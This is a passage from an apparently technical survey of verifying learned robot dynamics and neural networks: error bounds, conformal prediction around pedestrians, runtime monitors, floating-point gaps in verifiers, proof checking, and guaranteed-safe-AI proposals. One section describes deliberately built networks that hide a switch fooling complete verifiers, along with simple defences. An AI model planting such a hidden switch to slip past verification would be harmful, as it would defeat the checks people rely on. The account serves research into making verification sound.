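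The planner accepts only states and inputs within a certain distance of training points where the model was accurate, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space. It also requires a controller that can correct each step's error in the next step, so errors don't accumulate as they did for the puck. After every step, the controller chooses an input that would bring the robot back onto the plan if the model were exact, so the robot lands within one step's error of the plan. The proof that such an input exists requires at least as many controls as state variables, which rules out cars and ordinary quadcopters.

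A simulated quadcopter met this requirement because its model had six position and angle variables and six velocity commands. The researchers trained the model on nine million samples, which is fewer than four per axis in a 12-dimensional space. L was about 0.22, so samples could be more than half a unit away and still be useful. The error bound was 0.134, and in 100 flights without obstacles the quadcopter stayed within about 0.01 of its plan. When it followed plans from a standard planner that ignored the model's limits, the quadcopter's largest deviation averaged 10.6.

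The bound was tighter for a simulated robot arm with seven joints: it was 0.111, and the largest deviation in 20 runs around an obstacle was 0.107. None of the runs ended in a collision, but coming within 4% of the bound in so few runs leaves little margin if L was underestimated.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is another way to learn f, and it also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes it as especially popular for this purpose. The user first chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values of f at two points should be related. For each new point, the process returns a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and grows with distance from it.

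With the most common kernel and one exact measurement at distance r, the standard deviation is

```
σ = √(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²))
```

where ℓ is the distance over which values remain related. At r = 0.1ℓ it is about 0.10, and at r = ℓ it is about 0.80. For exact data, the error bound is

```
|f − μ|  ≤  B·σ
```

B is a norm, defined by the chosen kernel, that measures how large f is and how sharply it varies. Close to the measurement, σ is roughly r/ℓ, so the bound is roughly (B/ℓ)·r. This has the same form as K_f·d, with B/ℓ as the Lipschitz constant.

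The hidden sine wave is therefore no easier to exclude. Adding it to f doesn't change the values at the measured points, so μ and σ stay the same, but B becomes much larger. Data can provide a lower bound on B but cannot provide an upper bound. If a user chooses too small a B, or a kernel that doesn't suit f, the resulting error bound looks precise but may be wrong.

Gaussian processes have an advantage when the measurements contain random errors, because a similar bound still holds with a chosen probability. The method of Knuth and colleagues requires deterministic motion, because two measurements at the same point with different results would imply an infinite slope. They argue that over long predictions, the region of uncertainty of a Gaussian process grows without limit unless a feedback controller is already available. Gaussian processes would also pose a practical problem for an SMT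 solver, since the formula for μ usually contains one exponential for every sample.

### Fewer samples through stronger assumptions

Two members of the 2022 team later found a more efficient way to learn the oscillator's dynamics. In *Learning Koopman-based Stability Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2024) fit the model to 100 five-second trajectories recorded 50 times a second, or about 25,000 states, without needing measured rates of change. The largest error at the samples fell to about 0.000004, and the margin β fell to 0.002.

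The proof uses the same bound, with K_f assumed known and d = 0.0003. Covering the square where the trajectories started takes at least 20 million points at that distance, and the true rate of change must be known at each one. So 25,000 states may be enough to learn the model but are far too few to certify it this way. The paper doesn't report how many points it used for the certificate. The certified region also extends beyond the area that supplied the data, which the paper justifies on the grounds that the oscillator's equations are known to be polynomials.

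Knowing the form of the equations can remove the need for a Lipschitz constant. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a dictionary, a list of terms that includes every term in the true equations. Only the coefficients are unknown, and each measurement gives linear equations for them.

Suppose an engineer knows that the polynomial puck's drift per step has the form a + b·x + c·x² and measures drifts of 0, 0.02 and 0.08 m at x = 0, 1 and 2 m. The only coefficients that fit are a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0.02, which give the exact equation. A hidden term such as x·(x − 1)·(x − 2) would be zero at all three points, but it contains x³, which is not in the dictionary.

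In their hardest example, with two state variables and a dictionary of six terms including exponentials and squared sines, a trajectory of length seven was enough to build the model. The team then gave the model to dReal as if it were a known equation. They looked for a barrier certificate whose value may rise by up to 0.1 in one step but must not rise overall across two consecutive steps. Unsafe states must have values above 0.1, so a system that starts at or below zero never reaches an unsafe state. dReal rejected the first candidate and proved the second, which would have failed the ordinary condition that forbids any rise.

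This proof has no error margin, so it depends on exact data. If the engineer measures the puck at x = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m with errors of up to 1 mm, the estimate of c can be off by 0.2, ten times its true value. Taking more measurements, or spacing them further apart, would reduce this error. The paper cites methods for noisy data and for dictionaries that leave out terms of limited size, but its own examples use neither.

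### From simulation to hardware

All the tests described so far in this section ran in simulation, where a program can read the exact state. The racing tests in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) also ran in simulation, but the method learns more from data. One network learns the car's dynamics, a second learns a controller and a third learns a barrier function. A small optimisation program then adjusts the planner's commands to keep the car on the safe side of the barrier.

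On 200 new obstacle layouts, the planner alone had 12 unsafe runs, and the version with the learned barrier had none. With only 200 runs, that version's true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). A more informative comparison is with a conventional safety filter, which used an exact barrier for a simplified car model that ignores how the tyres behave. Between 29% and 35% of its runs were unsafe.

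Vamsi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the adjusted command can differ from the one the true dynamics, controller and barrier would give. Like the other bounds, it requires knowing how wrong the learned models are. The limit does not show that the car avoids every collision.

Their simulator supplied the rates of change directly. On a real car, they would have to calculate these rates from recorded states or train on the states alone. Calculating the rates amplifies noise. If two position measurements 0.02 s apart are each off by up to 1 mm, the calculated speed can be wrong by 0.1 m/s. With distances in metres and times in seconds, that is more than four times the total error the path-following certificate allows.

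## Pedestrians and other vehicles: error bounds that hold with a stated probability

The error bounds described so far require either known equations or a limit on how fast the motion can change. For people and drivers, only crude physical limits are available. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 4 m after two seconds, and a robot that avoided the whole disc around every person could hardly move on a busy pavement.

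Most of those positions are very unlikely. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* that it is unreasonable to expect a car waiting at a red light to accelerate suddenly through the junction. Conformal prediction replaces the worst case with a radius that the prediction error exceeds with at most a chosen probability. It needs recordings of how people move, but no equation for their motion.

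### A radius from ranked errors

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers have 99 recorded walks that they did not use to train it. They run the network on each walk, measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and sort the 99 errors. If they accept a failure probability a of 0.05, the radius is the error with this rank:

```
(n + 1)·(1 − a), rounded up  =  100 · 0.95  =  95
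```

The radius is therefore the 95th smallest error. If a new pedestrian's walk is drawn in the same way as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the first 95 places, and so lies within the radius, is 95%. This argument holds for any network, though a poor one gets a larger radius. Formally, it requires the walks to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them, including the new one, would not change their joint probability.

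The 95% is an average over possible sets of recordings as well as over new pedestrians. A set of 99 walks has about a 2.5% chance of giving a radius that covers fewer than 90% of new pedestrians.

A safety query needs a radius for every step of the path. The simplest way to cover 20 steps together is to split the total failure probability of 0.05 equally, which leaves 0.0025 per step. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum, so all 20 radii hold together with a probability of at least 95%. A finite radius at each step requires at least 399 recorded walks, because the rank (n + 1) · 0.9975 must not exceed the number of walks, n. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

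Another way is to score each walk by its largest error over all steps and rank the scores. In principle, 19 walks are then enough for any number of steps. But the first step gets the same radius as the last, although predictions are usually more accurate early on. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore measures errors in standard deviations before taking the largest.

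### The radius in the solver query

In a constructed example, a robot starts in the puck's box and moves as the puck did, at 1 m/s along x. A network predicts that a person will walk towards it at the same speed on a parallel line, 1.2 m to the side. The radii of robot and person add up to 0.5 m. The conformal radius r limits two error variables per step, much as ε did for the puck:

```
Person       Xₖ = 2 − 0.1k + uₖ   and   Yₖ = 1.2 + vₖ
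Radius       uₖ² + vₖ² ≤ r²                              for k = 1, …, 20
Violation    (xₖ − Xₖ)² + (yₖ − Yₖ)² < 0.25              for some k
```

Unlike the puck's errors, these do not accumulate, because the network predicts the whole path at once and r bounds the total error at each step.

The robot is always at least 1.15 m from the predicted position. With r = 0.6 m, the person stays at least 0.55 m from the robot and the query is unsat. With r = 0.7 m, the query is sat because the person and the robot can be 0.45 m apart at step 10.

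The unsat verdict is certain: no path within r of the prediction leads to a violation at any of the 20 steps. The probability that the real path stays within r is at least 1 − a, provided the new walk is drawn like the calibration walks. Together, these facts mean that in at most a fraction a of encounters, on average, the solver returns unsat and the robot still gets too close. (This assumes that the robot itself moves exactly as modelled.)

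The fraction of *approved* encounters that fail can be larger than a. If the solver approves only half of all encounters, every failure could be among them, so with a = 0.05 up to 10% of the approved encounters could fail. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each type of situation separately. If nine encounters in ten take place on straight pavements, where the radius always holds, and the rest at junctions, the radius could fail in half of the junction encounters and still hold 95% of the time overall.

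For a failure probability of one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded walks. The radius also doesn't limit how far the person strays in the cases where the bound fails. Similarly, *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set need not be close to the full reachable set.

Conformal prediction can also calibrate a network that imitates a slow reachability program. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2026) does this but describes the resulting coverage as weaker than a proof of containment. Users who need such a proof have to run the slow program.

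### A planner among simulated pedestrians

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used the radii in a planner that keeps the robot at least a safety distance plus the radius away from each predicted position. At every step, the planner makes new predictions and a new plan but carries out only the plan's first step, so the safety proof needs only the radii for predictions one step ahead, which are usually the smallest. The proof also assumes that the planner always finds a plan.

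The first test used ORCA, which simulates how people avoid one another, to model three pedestrians. The researchers trained the predictor on 2,000 trajectories, calibrated it on another 2,000 and tested it on 500. They split a = 0.05 over 20 steps of an eighth of a second, so each radius was the 1,996th smallest of 2,000 errors. In 498 of the 500 test cases, the errors of the predictions made at the start stayed within the radii at every step.

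That is 99.6%, well above the required 95%. Splitting a allows for the possibility that failures at different steps happen on different trajectories. In practice, a person who has strayed from the prediction at one step has usually strayed at the next too, so the split makes the radii larger than necessary.

In the second test, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. It broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs. The experiment did not meet the conditions of the theorem behind the 95% guarantee, although Lindemann and colleagues take the result as confirmation of it. Each run had 60 steps, but the researchers split a, the allowed 5% probability of failure, over only 30 because they had few calibration trajectories. Over a full run, radii calculated this way all hold at once with a probability of only 90%. For each number of steps ahead, the researchers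 also used the smallest of the radii they had calculated at different times. They also let the planner fall short of the required distance when it could find no other plan. The result is still encouraging, although after one failure in 100 runs the true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% (at 95% confidence).

### Vehicles with several possible futures

A car at a junction may turn or go straight on, and a single disc large enough for both would block most of the junction. Many predictors therefore output a mixture of Gaussians, bell-shaped distributions that each describe one option and have their own probability. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose work appeared in a journal in 2026, turn this mixture into a reachable set. Their program, FORCE-OPT, draws an ellipse around the centre of each Gaussian and chooses the sizes that give the smallest total area:

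```
minimise      A₁·c₁ + … + A_K·c_K
subject to    p₁·(1 − e^(−c₁/2)) + … + p_K·(1 − e^(−c_K/2))  ≥  τ
```

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, cᵢ sets the size of its ellipse, and Aᵢ is the area of that ellipse when cᵢ is 1. The ellipses together must contain a share τ of the predicted probability. The problem is convex, and a computer can solve it in microseconds.

If two options have equally wide Gaussians and probabilities of 90% and 10%, and τ is 0.95, the best solution covers 97.2% of the likely Gaussian and 75% of the unlikely one. The total area is 17% smaller than if both ellipses covered 95%. If the probabilities were 98% and 2%, the unlikely option would get no ellipse.

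The predicted probabilities may be wrong, so FORCE-OPT next calibrates the ellipses on recorded examples. For each example, it calculates the factor by which it would have to enlarge the ellipses for one of them to contain the true position. It ranks these factors and uses a high-ranking one to scale the ellipses for new predictions. An ellipse of size zero stays at zero when scaled, so the set can still miss a rare turn.

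The paper's formula for the guarantee subtracts a term that it should add. Suppose 5% of 1,000 calibration examples lie outside the scaled set. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new example lies outside is below 0.05 + 0.039, but the paper's formula gives 0.05 − 0.039.

The program also compares other vehicles' movements with the predictions while the car drives. If the movements fit the predictions poorly, it enlarges the ellipses, and if confidence falls below a certain level, it falls back on worst-case reachability.

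Chakraborty and colleagues tested FORCE-OPT on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and report the best balance between missed dangers and false alarms among the methods compared. At one junction, the uncalibrated predictor's ellipses missed the other vehicle's true positions, while the worst-case set overlapped the planned path and caused a false alarm. FORCE-OPT's set contained the true positions and stayed clear of the path. (The paper calls a monitor "complete" if it flags every unsafe plan and "sound" if it flags no safe one, which reverses the usual meanings in verification.)

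### When people react to the robot

Other road users can react to the plan under test when a car carries it out on the road, but not in a recording, so their paths on the road may follow a different distribution from the calibration data. For example, recordings of people crossing in front of slow cars do not show what people do when a car accelerates. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot does not change how pedestrians move, and argue that this is roughly true if it drives cautiously.

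Recalibrating with the robot present does not solve the problem on its own, because the radius determines how the robot drives, which affects how people move, which changes the radius the robot needs.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, adjust the radius during operation. They replace the fixed failure probability a with a value aₜ that changes after every prediction:

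```
aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ·(a − missₜ)
```

Here missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast aₜ adjusts. With a = 0.05 and γ = 0.001, a miss lowers aₜ by 0.00095, so the next radius is larger or unchanged. Each hit raises aₜ by 0.00005, so 19 hits cancel out one miss. In the long run, about 5% of one-step predictions miss, however people behave.

But this is only an average over time, and the misses can be consecutive. With these numbers, more than 50 predictions in a row could miss before aₜ reaches zero and the rule makes the radius unlimited. At 20 predictions a second, the robot would use too small a radius for over two and a half seconds, possibly while someone is stepping in front of it.

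The moving obstacle in the experiments was a frisbee thrown at a simulated drone, so the experiments did not test reactions. Dixit and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each failure probability. At a = 0.05, the planner found a plan in 80.9% of them and avoided the frisbee every time it did. At a = 0.025, it found a plan in 83.8% and avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. They attribute the missing plans to sudden changes in the radius. With a Kalman filter, a standard method that assumed normally distributed errors, the planner found a plan in about 97% of simulations and then always avoided the frisbee. The adaptive method's advantage was that the drone swerved less.

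A more direct reply comes from Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. They start with a radius r that is large enough to be safe, drive with it many times, and calculate a new conformal radius q from the recorded errors. Switching straight to q would change how the car drives and might make q too small. They therefore add an allowance for people's reactions, which is at most κ times the change in radius:

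```
r_new = q + κ·(r − r_new)          so          r_new = (q + κ·r) / (1 + κ)
```

If r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 m. The car then drives with this radius, and the procedure repeats.

They tested this in a simulation in which a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car but the predictor does not account for the reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was for 90% of paths to stay within the radius throughout. With the allowance, the radius settled at about 0.78 and the method met the target. A fixed radius of about 0.54, calculated without the car's influence, covered almost none of the paths. Recalibrating without the allowance also failed almost completely in the early rounds but recovered once the radius had settled. These failures do not necessarily mean collisions, since the simulated pedestrian leaves the predicted area by moving away from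 the car.

In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m and coverage stayed above 90%, but no collisions occurred under any method, even those without the allowance. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions together, so they hardly changed their behaviour. The study also used the largest of the five drones' separate radii. Contrary to its claim, this does not ensure protection against all five at once, because each drone could leave its predicted area in a different 10% of runs.

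The allowance depends on Lipschitz constants, which bound how strongly people react. As with the unknown systems in the previous section, data can provide an estimate of these constants but not a guaranteed upper limit. For some reactions, no such constant exists. If a pedestrian is undecided between crossing and waiting, a tiny change in the car's speed may change the decision and shift the pedestrian's path by metres. The method also needs many runs of the same encounter for every update, which is easy in a simulation but much harder on a street.

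### What a silent monitor leaves open

A robot can also check each planned movement just before carrying it out. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) compares several such monitors on PushT, a collection of demonstrations in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Each window lasts 3.2 seconds and contains the pusher's positions and the target positions that served as commands. The test used 700 normal windows and 5,250 altered ones, made with six kinds of edit at five strengths each. Some edits shifted or delayed the positions, and others reordered or moved the targets.

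The simplest monitor uses five small networks to predict each next position and measures the largest disagreement with the planned one, called the residual. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen altered window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Plain residual | 0.982 |
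| Residual, scaled by how much the five networks disagree | 0.972 |
| Largest of the scaled residual and two measures of unusual variation | 0.957 |
| Disagreement among the five networks alone | 0.828 |
| Unusual variation in the positions alone | 0.592 |

Combining several warning signs was therefore worse than using the residual alone. However, the test favours the residual, because every edit changed either the positions or the targets but not both, which creates the kind of mismatch that the residual measures.

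The labels record only whether someone had altered a window, not whether the movement was dangerous. A plan that steers a robot smoothly into a pedestrian has a small residual if the robot would move that way. The residual is also small if the plan and the monitor rely on models with the same mistake. In PushT, the monitor doesn't receive the position of the block. As Or writes, the absence of an alarm "does not certify safety". With ModelPlex, by contrast, the runtime checks come from a safety proof, so passing them means that the proved safety property holds as long as the proof's assumptions do.

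A conformal threshold would not close this gap. The study sets the alarm threshold at the 571st smallest of 600 scores from normal windows, the rank conformal prediction would give for a = 0.05. If the windows were exchangeable, at most 5% of new normal windows would cause a false alarm. The study does not claim this bound, since many windows come from the same demonstration. Even if the windows were independent, the threshold would limit only false alarms, because calibration on normal movements does not measure how many dangerous ones go undetected.

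## Verified networks that misbehave when run

A solver treats a network as a formula over the real numbers, but a robot's computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which stores only a limited number of digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. After every operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. This makes the order of addition matter:

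```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

Near a hundred million, the numbers that single precision can store are 8 apart, so adding 1 in the first line changes nothing. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, has the same problem with larger numbers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as zero when it works from left to right.

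Every neuron computes such a sum, often with hundreds of terms. The order of addition depends on the software library and the processor, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. One set of weights therefore describes several slightly different functions, and the solver's formula may match none of them.

### Certificates that fail on a computer

Most research on this gap concerns image classifiers. The claim to verify is robustness, which means that changing an image by less than a given amount never changes its label.

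Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify. This verifier translates a ReLU network into linear constraints, with integer variables that record whether each neuron is active, and passes them to an optimiser such as Gurobi. It is complete in theory, but Gurobi calculates with rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then looked for a permitted change that altered the label when the network ran.

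They tried 64 images on each of five implementations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and made the network misbehave in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation that used the Winograd method, a fast way to compute image filters with larger rounding errors, misbehaved most often, in 32 of its 64 cases. Each of the others misbehaved in 8 to 18 cases.

CROWN avoided false certificates here because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the darkened versions. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically to make CROWN issue a false certificate, and all five implementations violated that certificate. Verifiers merge some layers before the analysis to save time, and the merged weights round differently from the original ones.

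Zombori and colleagues also assumed that an attacker supplies the network. Their network contains very large numbers that cancel, as in the sum above, and a small number that determines the output. The network adds these numbers in an order that preserves the small one, but the solver's calculation loses it. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three optimisers.

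They then used the same effect to hide a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. MIPVerify reported that a permitted change could cause an error for 4.38% of test images, the same figure as for the original network. The true figure for the altered network was 100%. In less thorough tests of other verifiers, Neurify wrongly declared all 1,000 images safe, nnenum 180 of 980, and RefinePoly 33 of 980. Neurify's result may be due to an ordinary bug. An older tool, ReluVal, gave the right answer on a simple version of the network but could not process the classifier.

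This attack is easy to defend against. Randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its value doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy but upsets the exact cancellation. This permanently disables the switch in about half of cases. In one case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

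A verifier can do its own arithmetic correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the deployed network. Its bounds contain every output the network would give in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results, so its output may lie outside them. A malicious network can even behave as expected on one computer and switch labels on another that adds in a different order, so tests on the first computer would miss the fault.

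Murray (2026) demonstrates this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a formally proved certifier that calculates only with exact fractions. It certifies an image if the winning label's score leads every other score by more than a Lipschitz constant times the permitted change. For three normally trained classifiers, Murray's search found false certificates only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. It found none at the usual sizes, from 0.14 to 0.3. After Murray altered the weights so that large internal values cancelled, the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at those sizes, although the classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

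Strictly speaking, a running network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. The constant K_φ in the stability proof for unknown systems therefore applies only to the network computed without rounding.

### When rounding matters for motion

For a moving object, the importance of rounding error depends on its size relative to the clearance. As a constructed example, suppose a small network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and no biases replaces the puck's motion equations. The absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to at most 2, and the puck's coordinates stay below 2.5 m.

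One rounding in single precision changes a number by at most 2⁻²⁴ of its size. In a sum of 16 products, each product goes through at most 16 roundings. The sum is therefore off by at most about 16 · 2⁻²⁴, or one millionth, of the combined size of its terms. ReLU doesn't round, so each layer doubles the old error at most and adds a new one:

```
Layer 1    terms up to  5 m      error ≤              5 millionths of a metre
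Layer 2    terms up to 10 m      error ≤ 2·5  + 10 = 20 millionths
Output     terms up to 20 m      error ≤ 2·20 + 20 = 60 millionths
```

Rounding changes the prediction by at most 0.06 mm in each coordinate. Murray derives a more general bound of the same form, which also covers biases. If engineers measured the model error ε by running the network, the exact network in the solver's formula could be off by another 0.06 mm. An ε of 10 mm then becomes 10.06 mm, and the puck's proof still holds because it works for ε up to about 12.8 mm. The actual rounding error is usually much smaller, because the errors partly cancel.

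In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits and is common on specialised hardware, the same bound is about 47 cm, and the proof fails.

Even single precision can be too coarse if a query has almost no margin, and an unsat verdict doesn't show how small the margin is. One of the earlier pucks cleared the post by about 0.17 mm, and three steps of worst-case rounding could erase that gap. The certificate for the path-following robot had a margin of about 0.0003. Rounding error in a sum of 200 terms can reach 0.000012 times their combined size, so terms with a combined size of 25 could erase that margin.

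A tiny error can also have a large effect when a network is used to select between actions. If ACAS Xu's scores for "strong left" and "strong right" are almost equal, an error in the seventh digit may change which way the aircraft turns.

### Making room for rounding

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding stores a lower bound, always rounded down, and an upper bound, always rounded up. In the sum at the start of this section, 100,000,000 + 1 becomes the interval from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 leaves the interval from 0 to 8, which contains both answers.

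Accounting for rounding can make intervals too wide to prove anything. When ERAN, a verifier that accounts for rounding, ran in single precision, it lost most of its certificates on most of the five image models in Murray's comparison. Murray's own method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Comparing the network's single-precision and double-precision outputs before deployment recovers most of those lost certificates. The method doesn't cover tanh networks, because computing tanh introduces rounding errors of its own.

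Such bounds also apply only to certain implementations. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to the Winograd method or a shorter number format can invalidate them, and ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to verify slightly more than necessary, for example robustness to changes of up to 0.1 when 0.09999 is enough. The margin has to come from a proven bound like the 0.06 mm above. A guessed margin guarantees nothing, because the rounding error grows with the numbers inside the network, and an attacker can make those large enough for the error to exceed the margin.

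Jia and Rinard also suggest quantization, which restricts weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes all numerical error, so the solver and the robot compute the same function. But such networks are harder to train, and researchers had studied their verification much less than that of ordinary networks.

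### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers analyse a program's code, including its rounding, so in principle they could detect errors that don't occur in real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of such an error. In real arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

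Eight software verifiers were tested on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh hardly helped.

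The gap can also cause false alarms. Manino and colleagues translated networks and their properties from the verifier competition into C. Other tools had found counterexamples for 208 of these properties, but for two of the 208, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. One concerned ground robot navigation and the other the Van der Pol oscillator.

### Proofs that a small program can check

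Verifiers are complicated programs and also contain ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on small networks with counterexamples deliberately hidden so that the usual search methods tend to miss them. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Kaulen and colleagues note that every query in the competition's version of the benchmark is sat, so an unsat verdict probably indicates a bug.

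A sat verdict is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. For an unsat verdict, the verifier has to record its reasoning in a form that another program can check. The earlier two-neuron network shows how. The claim was that h(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) never exceeds 0.6. For x below zero, h is 0. Otherwise the first neuron outputs x, and if f is the second neuron's output, a counterexample would have to satisfy these three conditions:

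```
f ≥ 0                 multiply by 1/2
f ≥ 2x − 1            multiply by 1/2
x − f > 0.6           multiply by 1
---------------------------------------
Sum:   x > x + 0.1
```

The sum is impossible, so there is no counterexample. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The solver has to find the multipliers, but a checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do exactly with fractions.

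*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that with d variables, d + 1 nonzero multipliers are enough. The example has two variables and uses three multipliers. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

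A complete proof needs one list of multipliers for each case. It also needs lists for the lemmas, which are bounds the verifier derived along the way. Verifiers store many lemmas that the final proof never uses. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove these by working backwards from each contradiction and keeping only the lemmas it depends on.

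They also remove lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. In the example, the two sides of the sum differ by 0.1. If the second condition had been a lemma and the original bound had been only 0.1 looser (f ≥ 2x − 1.1), the sum would have been x > x + 0.05. That is still impossible, so the proof wouldn't need the lemma.

Isac and colleagues added this to a version of Marabou that produces proofs. These are the averages per query for four of their six sets of problems:

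| Networks | Lists in proof: before | After | Checking time: before | After | Verification time: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | 266 s | 295 s |
| Certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | 87 s | 93 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | 0.55 s | 0.58 s |
| Image classifiers | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | 1,278 s | 1,583 s |

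For the image classifiers, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it. A variant of the method adds at most 10% to their verification time, but its proofs are somewhat larger.

Smaller proofs also save memory. Of 180 ACAS Xu queries, the original version answered 123 and ran out of memory on the other 57. With the method used in the table, Marabou answered 148, ran out of memory on 11, and reached the five-hour limit on 21. On one query, some versions produced a proof that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on that query, which is the kind of problem that checking should expose.

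These experiments used Marabou's own checker. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so its results are also subject to rounding. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a successor written in a language that let its developers both run the checker and prove it correct. Doing the same for a whole verifier would be nearly infeasible, because mature verifiers are large libraries that run on several platforms. A correct checker catches the verifier's mistakes, but the proof still applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so the deployed network also needs a bound on its rounding error.

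Proof assistants can check the theory behind such a bound, as Lean checked some of the certificates in *LLM2Cert*. Murray developed the theory and its formal proofs with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq, another proof assistant, checked every step, and Murray reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorems. The separate program that issues the certificates is written in Python and has no correctness proof, so Rocq would not catch a mistake in translating the theory into code.

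## Large world models and the proposal to require proofs

If a small program can check a proof, it doesn't matter who or what produced the proof or the plan it is about. David Dalrymple and co-authors base a general approach to AI safety on this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The co-authors include Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex, and Alessandro Abate, who worked on Fossil and neural abstractions.

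The proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this certificate. The guarantee can also be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

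The puck query already contains all three. Its motion equations and error variables are the world model, the required distance from the post is the specification, and the SMT solver is the verifier. For a constructed example closer to what the proposal is for, suppose a large AI system plans the movements of a kitchen robot:

```
World model      robot: known equations, error at most ε per step
                 person: any path at up to 2 m/s
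Specification    robot and person at least 0.5 m apart while the robot moves
Verifier         is there a start, an error sequence and a path that break this?
Gate             unsat: carry out the plan        any other answer: brake
```

The planner can have any number of parameters, because the verifier analyses only the finished plan. Nath and colleagues likewise left their generative planner out of the verification. But the brake must also be safe, so someone has to prove in advance that the robot can always stop in time, as Teuber and colleagues did for cruise control.

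Dalrymple and co-authors rank world models by how much trust they deserve. A black-box network trained on data ranks low, a model that experts can read and audit ranks higher, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws ranks higher still. Most world models that researchers were building for robots in 2026 belong near the bottom of this ranking.

### The British programme

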